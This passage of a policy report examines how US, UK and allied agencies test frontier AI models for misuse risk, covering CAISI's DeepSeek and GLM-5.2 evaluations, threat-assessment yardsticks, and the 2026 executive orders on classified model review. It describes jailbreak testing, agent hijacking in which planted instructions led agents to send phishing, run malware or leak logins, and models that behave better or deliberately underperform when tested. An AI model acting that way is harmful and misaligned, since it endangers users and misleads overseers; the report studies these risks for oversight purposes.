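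None of this establishes how capable a model must be to be dangerous. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 compares the model with others but sets no score at which it would become dangerous. Thresholds such as OpenAI's "Critical" level describe a danger in words, so someone has to judge whether a model's scores amount to it.

### Testing the safeguards

Testers run separate tests on the public version of a model to see how hard an ordinary user would find it to misuse, because capability tests with safeguards switched off don't measure this. CAISI's cyber safeguards test has 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose. Testers first make each request plainly, then try 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past refusals, and report the one that works best on each model.

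CAISI counts refusals and also measures how much relevant detail an answer contains, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce something useless. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated bad purpose. The second result is more worrying because an attacker has no reason to state a bad purpose. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct, so a model that gives detailed but false answers would look dangerous.

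For an open-weight model, these tests show only how easy misuse is through prompting, since users can also remove the refusals.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that became a political argument as well as a technical one. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

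The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI published detailed scores for most of these models that December, in its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The table shows some of these scores as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
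|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

DeepSeek V3.1 scored at least 30 points below the best American model on both cyber benchmarks. It trailed gpt-oss, an American model that is also open-weight, by only 5.5 points on one and 9.5 on the other, and it beat gpt-oss on the three remaining benchmarks in the table. The large cyber gap was therefore at least partly between closed and open-weight models, not only between America and China.

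The security results were more one-sided. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that someone else's agent will read. In simulated workplaces, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow such instructions. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. (A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the rates behind it. Twelve times 1% is 12%, but twelve times 5% is 60%.)

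The jailbreaking result is most relevant to augmented risk because it concerns people who want to misuse the model, while hijacking mainly endangers the model's own users. The evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, which is a foreign influence issue.

A weaker model can be more useful to an attacker if it refuses less. DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 36% of the CVE-Bench tasks. If it also complied with 94% of an attacker's requests, it would deliver a working result about 34% of the time. An American model that solved two-thirds of the tasks but complied with only 8% of requests would do so about 5% of the time. This is only an illustration, since it combines results from different tests and assumes the attacker tries once, with a single jailbreak. But a report that DeepSeek "lags" doesn't necessarily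 mean its models are less useful to attackers.

The fiercest objections came from a developer who makes uncensored models. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes several distinct complaints:

- The evaluation contains no evidence of spyware or hidden back doors in the weights, though some readers took it that way.
- It blurs the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China and running the weights on one's own computer, where no data need leave the machine.
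- Outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks.
- CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with enough other open models or with early American ones, and it tested only for Chinese bias.

Hartford is right that weak refusals are not spyware, and that running a model locally avoids one of the main privacy risks. His complaint about open models is partly mistaken, because the comparison included gpt-oss. But adding Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral would have helped separate the effect of openness from that of nationality. As with DualChem, keeping benchmarks private prevents developers from training on the answers but also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

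The political complaint has some merit, because CAISI has an obvious conflict of interest: it has to advance American leadership in AI and also judge America's competitors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that CAISI called the results preliminary and said it was not endorsing any system.

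CAISI's later findings make it less likely that its staff simply report what political leaders want to hear. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that publicly available hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2. The 2025 technical findings deserve reasonable confidence, and much more than Lutnick's interpretation of them.

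### NIST's evaluation platform

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. In July 2026 another part of NIST launched a testing platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, with a different approach to the problem of private benchmarks. Outside organizations supply unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer models, and NIST runs the tests (NIST, 2026). Developers never see the data, so they can't train on it. NIST publishes each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty.

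The platform started with three tests and results from one model. The tests involve images of quantum devices, genomic data and events in videos. None measures how much a model could help with an attack, so the platform is not yet a national security test. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks and have it handle sensitive but unclassified government data. That could eventually let a water utility, for example, have models tested on its own control data without publishing the data.

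Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can opt out. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting a model's scores on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. In August, NIST published a separate draft method to help organizations design their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

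### Why scores mislead in both directions

A low score may mean the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. The answer-format prompt for GLM-5.2 is a mild case. A more serious one would be an agent that ran out of budget just before succeeding, or that refused a task it could have done. Attackers can also spend months learning how to use one model well, whereas an agency may have a few weeks to test it before release.

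The model may also recognize that it is being tested. In Journal of Cyber Policy's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia’s AI Safety Deficit*, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland compares this to a job interview, where a polished answer doesn't reveal how someone will behave at work. A model that behaves better when tested makes its safeguards look stronger than they are, while one that deliberately performs worse makes its abilities look weaker. Noetel's comparison doesn't show how inaccurate any particular score is. Testers can reduce the problem by making their tasks look like ordinary work.

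A model's high benchmark score can mislead if the model has seen similar problems in training. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's programming ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI measured it about 4 points behind the older Opus 4.6 on a public programming benchmark, and about 18 points behind on CAISI's own unpublished benchmark. Training on public problems probably explains some of this difference, but it may not explain all of it because the two benchmarks test different skills.

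An accurate high score can still exaggerate the danger, because the test leaves out part of the attack. UK AISI's cyber ranges had no security team to respond to alarms, and a question set on viruses doesn't require anyone to obtain materials. No test of a model can measure intent, because the testers supply the goal. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate the missing parts of the attack. Unless testers tried hard to raise it, a low score is weak evidence of safety.

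### From a test result to a threat assessment

To turn a test score into a threat assessment, analysts consider three things the test didn't measure: who would want to carry out the attack, whether those people could get the model, and whether they could reach any targets. For the browser scenario, an analyst might check whether gangs still find it profitable to attack hospitals, whether an open-weight model can already build the attack, and how many hospitals run old browsers.

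The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the national risk register uses data and models to estimate the likelihood of accidents and severe weather over five years. For terrorist and cyber attacks, it balances attackers' intent against their capability and looks only two years ahead. The shorter period makes sense because people's plans change more quickly than the climate.

Analysts then express likelihood in fixed phrases. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* sets out these phrases in a "probability yardstick", which is meant to stop analysts from writing that something "might" happen without saying how likely it is.

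| Phrase | Approximate chance |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

An invented example shows how a test result can change which of these phrases analysts use. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that a gang will try the browser attack within two years, a 90% chance that it can get a suitable model, a 60% chance that it finds an exposed hospital, and a 40% chance that the attack then works. Multiplying these gives about 17%, or "highly unlikely". If, after a new evaluation, they raise the chance that the attack works to 80%, the result rises to about 35%, or "unlikely". But if they also learn that the gang has only a 5% chance of trying, the result falls to about 2%, a "remote chance".

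Most of those figures would be judgments, and some would be guesses. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should separate judgments based on information from those based only on assumptions, and consider what would follow if an assumption were wrong. In the example, the test improves the estimate of whether the attack would work but not the estimate of intent.

### The NCSC's judgments

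The NCSC has published two assessments of how AI affects the cyber threat, drawing on both classified intelligence and open sources. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, looked ahead to 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. It rated the uplift AI would give three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack, on a scale where "uplift" is more than "moderate uplift".

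| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organized crime | Less skilled hackers and criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and other social engineering | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
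| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Removing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

As the table shows, a threat assessment adds to a test by distinguishing between attackers who use the same technology. Highly capable states had a realistic possibility of better malware because they might hold enough high-quality samples of existing malware to train a model, while ordinary criminals did not.

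The assessment assumed no major AI breakthrough before 2025 and told readers to keep that assumption under review. UK AISI's tests in 2026 suggest that the low ratings for moving through a network are now out of date, but don't show that the ratings were wrong at the time.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, again separates attackers by their resources. It expects only highly capable states to be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. Most other groups will "almost certainly" use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Skilled criminals are "highly likely" to focus on getting around safeguards and to sell the resulting tools as a service, which would help novices. The NCSC also considers it almost certain that companies selling hacking tools to governments will build AI into their products.

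The NCSC judgment that has held up least well is that advanced attacks fully automated from start to finish were "unlikely" by 2027, which means a 25–35% chance on the yardstick. In the GTG-1002 campaign a few months later, people still chose the targets and made the main decisions, as the NCSC had expected. But UK AISI's Zero Energy results make full automation look much closer, at least against networks with no security team.

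Even if such an attack happens before the end of 2027, the NCSC won't necessarily have been wrong, because about three in ten events that analysts call "unlikely" should happen. Readers can judge such forecasts only by checking, across many of them, whether events in each category happen about as often as the yardstick implies. The same document said that technical surprise was "likely".

The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defenses lagged or stayed the same. On the yardstick, that phrase means close to an even chance, though many readers would take it to mean a small but serious risk.

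A more serious limitation is that the yardstick measures how likely a claim is, not how large the effect will be. The NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by 2027, which would be true whether the increase was 2% or tenfold. A hospital deciding how much to spend on security needs some idea of the size, and neither assessment provides one. The assessments also don't connect their judgments to particular test scores, so an outsider can't tell how much a new evaluation should change them.

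### The Five Eyes statement

On June 22, 2026, the heads of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, signed a joint warning titled *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). It says that frontier models will probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it adds. The signatories included the head of Britain's NCSC and senior officials from CISA and the NSA.

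The statement is a call to action for company boards. It uses no probability yardstick, doesn't separate types of attacker, and presents no test results. CyberScoop notes that it doesn't specifically cite classified sources or methods. The agencies may well have relied on intelligence they couldn't mention, but readers can't tell, so the statement's authority comes from who signed it. Much of its argument matched what public experts had been saying for months.

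The agencies told organizations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, control who has access, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that these steps were not new. The thin evidence matters less because an organization that follows this advice benefits even if the forecast is wrong. It would matter much more if the agencies had used it to justify a measure with serious drawbacks, such as banning a model.

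A vague warning is also easy to cite in support of claims it doesn't make. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the statement, which doesn't mention China, underscored what his committee had heard about China being months or even weeks away from matching American frontier AI.

Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) gave somewhat more detail. It pointed to its earlier assessments and said attackers were already using AI to impersonate people, combine several weaknesses into one attack, and attempt attacks beyond their own skills. It also said the time defenders have to respond had in some cases fallen from days or weeks to hours. The Centre takes part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives it some direct experience of a restricted model, but its statement gives no figures from that work.

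### Asking experts

A government can ask experts for their judgment when there are few past cases and no test covers the whole risk. Australia has no national risk assessment, so the policy charity Good Ancestors used the British method for a survey published in August 2025. It surveyed 64 experts in AI and public policy, many from universities. According to The Strategist, they scored five threats: access to dangerous capabilities, misuse of open-weight models, unreliable agents, agents that exceed their authority, and loss of control.

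The experts estimated the chance that each threat would cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, meaning more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs. They then estimated how severe the harm would be if it happened. Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, ranked as the top priority. The experts gave it a 40–50% chance and expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in economic damage a year. They gave loss of control a 10–20% chance.

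The Strategist calls a probability of 10–20% "far from a remote chance", which is correct, but the same range is "highly unlikely" on the British yardstick. It also says that all five AI risks exceed traditional ones such as terrorist attacks on public transport. The British register assesses malicious risks over two years, not five, so that comparison needs care. A 45% chance of harm from dangerous capabilities over five years is equivalent to about 21% over two, if the risk is the same each year.

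The headline figures are also easy to combine wrongly. The 40–50% is the chance of passing a fairly low threshold, not the chance of hundreds of deaths. A single cyber attack that cost a large company $25 million would pass it. An average severity estimate can hide a disagreement between experts who expect expensive hacking and experts who fear an epidemic.

The choice of experts is the biggest reason for caution. Good Ancestors campaigns for stronger AI rules, and people who think AI is dangerous may be more willing to take such a survey. Knowledge of AI or public policy also doesn't give someone access to intelligence on which groups want to attack Australia. Even specialists can be badly wrong about uplift, as the forecasts for the novice laboratory trial showed.

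The survey's assumptions are still easier to inspect than those in the Five Eyes statement. Good Ancestors published its threat definitions, scenarios and method so that agencies could repeat the exercise. An Australian intelligence service could put the same questions to its own analysts, who know more about attackers' intent, and compare the answers.

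## Who carries out the assessments, and who sees the results

Until the summer of 2026, the main American tester of frontier models was CAISI, a small civilian office that published some of its findings. CAISI still tests models, but the NSA now decides which ones are capable enough to need special review, using a secret standard. In Britain, UK AISI works closely with the intelligence agencies and still publishes detailed results, many of them about American models.

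### The division of labor before 2026

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, divided testing among agencies by type of danger. It made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, the main point of contact for developers. The law firm Covington's summary, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), says the department had to set up voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release. The institute also had to write guidance for developers, set benchmarks and pass on advice about reducing risks, according to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*. The NSA was responsible for classified tests of hacking ability,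 and the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, was responsible for tests of nuclear and radiological risks.

The work was divided this way because testers can't tell whether a model's advice on weapon design is right unless they know the correct answer, and in the nuclear case the answer is secret. The division also let a developer deal with one civilian office while the specialists stayed behind their own security barriers.

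The Trump administration kept the office but changed its purpose. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the Commerce Department's complaint that earlier officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would promote American innovation, work with the defense and intelligence agencies, and review foreign systems.

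On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies could take part, and gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes.

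CAISI's public reports appear to have covered only a small share of its evaluations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the arrangement for frontier models:

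- Section 3(a) tells the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
- Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.
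- Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer plans a public launch on October 1 and wants to give hospitals and software makers access two weeks earlier, on September 17, the government could receive the model on August 18, 44 days before the public does.

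The threshold is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was outstanding at virology but ordinary at hacking wouldn't be covered. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements, but that testing has no formal role under the order.

The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that the order relies on existing funds, and that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

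How voluntary the review is in practice is debatable. The Commerce Department issued its order on Fable 5 only ten days after Trump signed this one. Section 3(c) of Trump's order limits only that order, not other legal powers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks companies have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. That seems plausible, though companies also have their own reasons to want a government's opinion on a risky model.

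### The memorandum that replaced NSM-25

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11. It rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum, NSM-25. It gives the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, and calls for a test range. Unlike Biden's memorandum, it does not include the Secretary of Commerce among its addressees.

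In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the Biden framework sent frontier testing through a civilian standards body and that the new approach brings it in-house. His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. Both can be right, since Nguyen is discussing who tests AI and Horowitz is mainly discussing who is accountable when commanders use it.

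For augmented risks, a narrower change in what gets tested matters more. The tests in NSPM-11 are meant to establish whether a system is reliable and secure for its American users, whereas NSM-25 also ordered tests of what a model could do for an attacker. Executive Order 14409 covers the cyber part of that work, but no public document seems to have replaced the parts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. NSPM-11's classified annex might replace them.

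### The halt to public reports

In the week after the executive order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. The White House had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements.

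Some officials thought the order gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power. The company had an interest in the outcome, because a familiar civilian tester is probably less likely to delay a product than a security agency is.

The halt had exceptions. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models must date from June or later, because the Chinese model came out that month. Results from CAISI's and UK AISI's tests of Kimi K3 also became public, and NIST has since announced that CAISI published practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. These exceptions are either general guidance or assessments of Chinese open-weight models. If that is the pattern, the US government tells the public how Chinese models perform but reports on new American models only as points of comparison.

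CAISI also had little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Fable 5 order but had little effect on the decision. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

### What has happened since August 2026

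The administration finished its framework for reviewing models by the beginning of August but has not published it. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process "productive", which does not reveal what the reviewers found. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

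According to leaked details in a Politico report cited by Semafor, the review covers only the top products of American developers and exempts cheaper ones. Exempting cheaper products saves effort, and the government can't expect Chinese companies to volunteer their models. But open-weight models are only months behind, so the models exempted next spring may be about as capable as those reviewed this autumn.

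CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so the name is not evidence that the center tests a different kind of system. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* still describes the center as industry's main government contact for testing.

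On the same day, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. By December 31 they are to set up internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls the White House describes are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. That would help prevent another Hugging Face incident but is less relevant to people who deliberately misuse a model.

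Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (October 4, 2026). The group has 120 days to report on AI risks, so its findings are unlikely before early 2027. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says that the group's scope includes biosecurity and that its charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would go further than anything in Executive Order 14409. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress has not authorized the group.

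In November the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton's. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the new task force will deal with foreign states, transnational criminals and fraudsters who try to compromise American AI.

CAISI's own position is uncertain. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center also has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center money and attention.

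One clear advantage of moving assessment closer to the intelligence agencies is that their officers know more than anyone else about who wants to carry out an attack, which a test can't measure. But they can read CAISSI's results even if it keeps publishing them.

### The British arrangement

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it can't compel a company to hand over a model or stop a release. The biggest formal difference is that Britain has one main testing body for frontier models, while the United States now has two overlapping processes.

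| | CAISSI | NSA-led review | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of body | Civilian | National security | Civilian, with close security links |
| Access to models | By agreement | Voluntary, up to 30 days | By agreement |
| Dangers tested | Several, including cyber and biology | Cyber | Several, including cyber and biology |
| Published results | Few since June 2026 | None | Regular |
| Can it block a release? | No | Not under the order | No |

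UK AISI has much more money than its US counterpart, CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one and says that UK AISI has more than three times the staff. Two trials a year like the laboratory trial with novices, at $1.9 million each, would use 38% of CAISI's budget.

Some results appear in the developers' own documents. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have shared its findings privately, so the documents are only suggestive evidence of what it found.

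UK AISI also has good connections to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. The NCSC reviewed the security design of its Zero Energy range. These links suggest that a testing body can both publish and work with intelligence agencies.

Zero Energy shows what publication adds. UK AISI disclosed its setup mistake along with the results, so outsiders could discount them accordingly. If an agency made the same mistake in a classified test, only a few cleared readers could notice it.

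One weakness of the British system is that UK AISI depends on the goodwill of companies in another country, which gives it a reason to be tactful about their products. The Fable 5 order applied to every foreign national, so on its face it also covered UK AISI's researchers.

Unlike either country, China has since 2023 required the developers of public chatbots to go through a government security review before launch. But the review concentrates on forbidden content, especially political speech, and the authorities don't publish test results for individual models. China also has no single equivalent of UK AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, is a network of existing institutes that represents the country abroad. Few Chinese developers publish their own safety tests, so outsiders know even less about China's assessments of its models than about America's.

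### The case for secrecy

The best reason to keep a test secret is that its tasks and solutions may show anyone who obtains them how to carry out an attack. A serious benchmark for an agency like the NSA could include unpatched software flaws or techniques the agency's own hackers use. As with DualChem, secrecy also stops developers from training their models on the answers.

Another reason to keep the results private is that they may be useful to the government's own hackers. Semafor argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new models, an advantage that could help with both offense and defense and that a state would want to keep private.

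A third, weaker argument for secrecy is that foreign thieves could use published scores to choose which model to steal. Companies already advertise how capable their models are. OpenAI, for example, announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The benefit of secrecy has to be measured against what an adversary can already read, just as uplift is measured against a baseline.

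Semafor also suggests that critics are wrong to imagine a hidden set of impressive safety tests, because the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. That may well be true, but it is a reason for more outside scrutiny, because researchers improve immature methods by criticizing one another's work.

### The case against secrecy

The main drawback of secrecy is that fewer people can find mistakes in the assessments. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older tests measured only whether an agent had finished its task, such as booking the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. The laboratory trial with novices had a similar problem, which researchers found only because they could reexamine the participants' notebooks.

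The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the Director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers have secure facilities and cleared staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

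An extra assessor could greatly reduce the chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the NSA's test missed one 10% of the time, and an independent team had the same failure rate, both would miss it only 1% of the time. If the second team ran the same benchmark, it would tend to make the same mistakes, and both would still miss the ability close to 10% of the time. The proposal is worth much more if the assessors can design their own tests. These centers are independent of the companies but not of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for many of them.

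Secrecy also leaves room for favoritism. During a public feud with Anthropic in 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it insisted on limits to military use of its models, and a federal court then blocked the designation, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). No public evidence shows that the NSA has applied its threshold unfairly to Anthropic or anyone else, but under the present rules there would be no public evidence even if it had.

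Favoritism could also affect who gets early access. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organizations had it in August, with no published criteria for choosing them. A small hospital group or a university laboratory may lose out to a company with better contacts. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organization does. Publishing them would reveal nothing about the tests, so there seems to be no security reason against it.

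The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds flaws helps with both. According to a Breaking Defense report that the Fudan paper cites, the NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos Preview despite the feud. Its staff might find a serious flaw in a common browser during a 30-day review. The order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, but section 3 doesn't require the NSA to report every flaw it finds with a covered model. Under an older interagency process, officials weigh disclosing a flaw against keeping it for intelligence work, mostly out of public view.

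Critics often compare AI with cars or medicines, whose safety tests are public. The comparison works for accidents but less well for misuse, because publishing a misuse test could help attackers, while publishing a crash test doesn't help anyone cause a crash. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues for public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Jake Taylor, who set up the center that is now CAISSI and now runs an AI company, was responding to news that developers' systems had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Public benchmarks suit that problem well, but publishing a benchmark made of working attacks would be a bad idea.

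### Publishing the threshold

De Mooy proposes a compromise of publishing the threshold and keeping the methods classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government publishes thresholds for encryption key length or processor performance so that companies can work out their obligations, but it keeps secret how it assesses the threat.

Her proposal is based on five questions that a developer, customer or member of Congress should be able to answer.

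| Question | What the public can learn from the order |
|---|---|
| What makes a model "covered"? | Advanced cyber capabilities above a secret threshold |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, with no rule for what happens when they run out |
| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen by the developer and the government, with no criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | The order describes no procedure |
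| What will the public hear, and when? | Nothing is required |

The difficulty is that nobody can read a model's abilities off its design as they could the length of an encryption key. Lawmakers have therefore often used the amount of computation in training, which a developer can estimate beforehand. De Mooy gives the earlier federal threshold as 10²⁶ operations and the EU's as 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb is:

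Training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nine times the European threshold and just under the American one. Better methods might let another developer build an equally capable model with a third as many operations, or 3 × 10²⁵. Some later training can also add a dangerous ability with very little computation. De Mooy therefore treats a computation threshold as a first screen, to be followed by tests of what the model can do.

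A threshold can also be a description in words. OpenAI publishes the conditions for its "Critical" cyber level and Anthropic publishes its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, with no obvious benefit to attackers. The NSA could publish something similar. People could still disagree about what the wording means, as Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons shows, but publishing it would at least let them debate it.

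One objection to publishing a threshold is that a developer could aim to stay just below it. If the model really is less capable, the threshold has served its purpose. If the developer has only trained the model to perform badly on tests, a secret threshold would give some protection, but a determined developer could guess roughly where it is. The compromise keeps the test tasks unpublished, which is a better defense.

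De Mooy also wants reviews to end in release by default unless the government invokes a named legal power, and asks for annual statistics on the number, length and outcome of reviews. Default release could be risky if testers find something alarming late in a review, though the government could then use its export powers, as it did with Fable 5. So few American companies build models at this level that readers of the statistics could often guess which company had a model held back, though its customers would probably have noticed anyway.

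The best arrangement seems to be to publish the thresholds, the existence of each review and its outcome, but keep the tasks and detailed results classified. This would protect nearly everything that could help an attacker. The arguments for also hiding the existence of a review are much weaker.

### Sharing assessments with allies

A national assessment is of limited use against a transnational risk if its results aren't shared with other countries. A bank in Ottawa may run the same software as one in New York, and an NSA report is of little use to either bank if the bank's own security staff can't read it.

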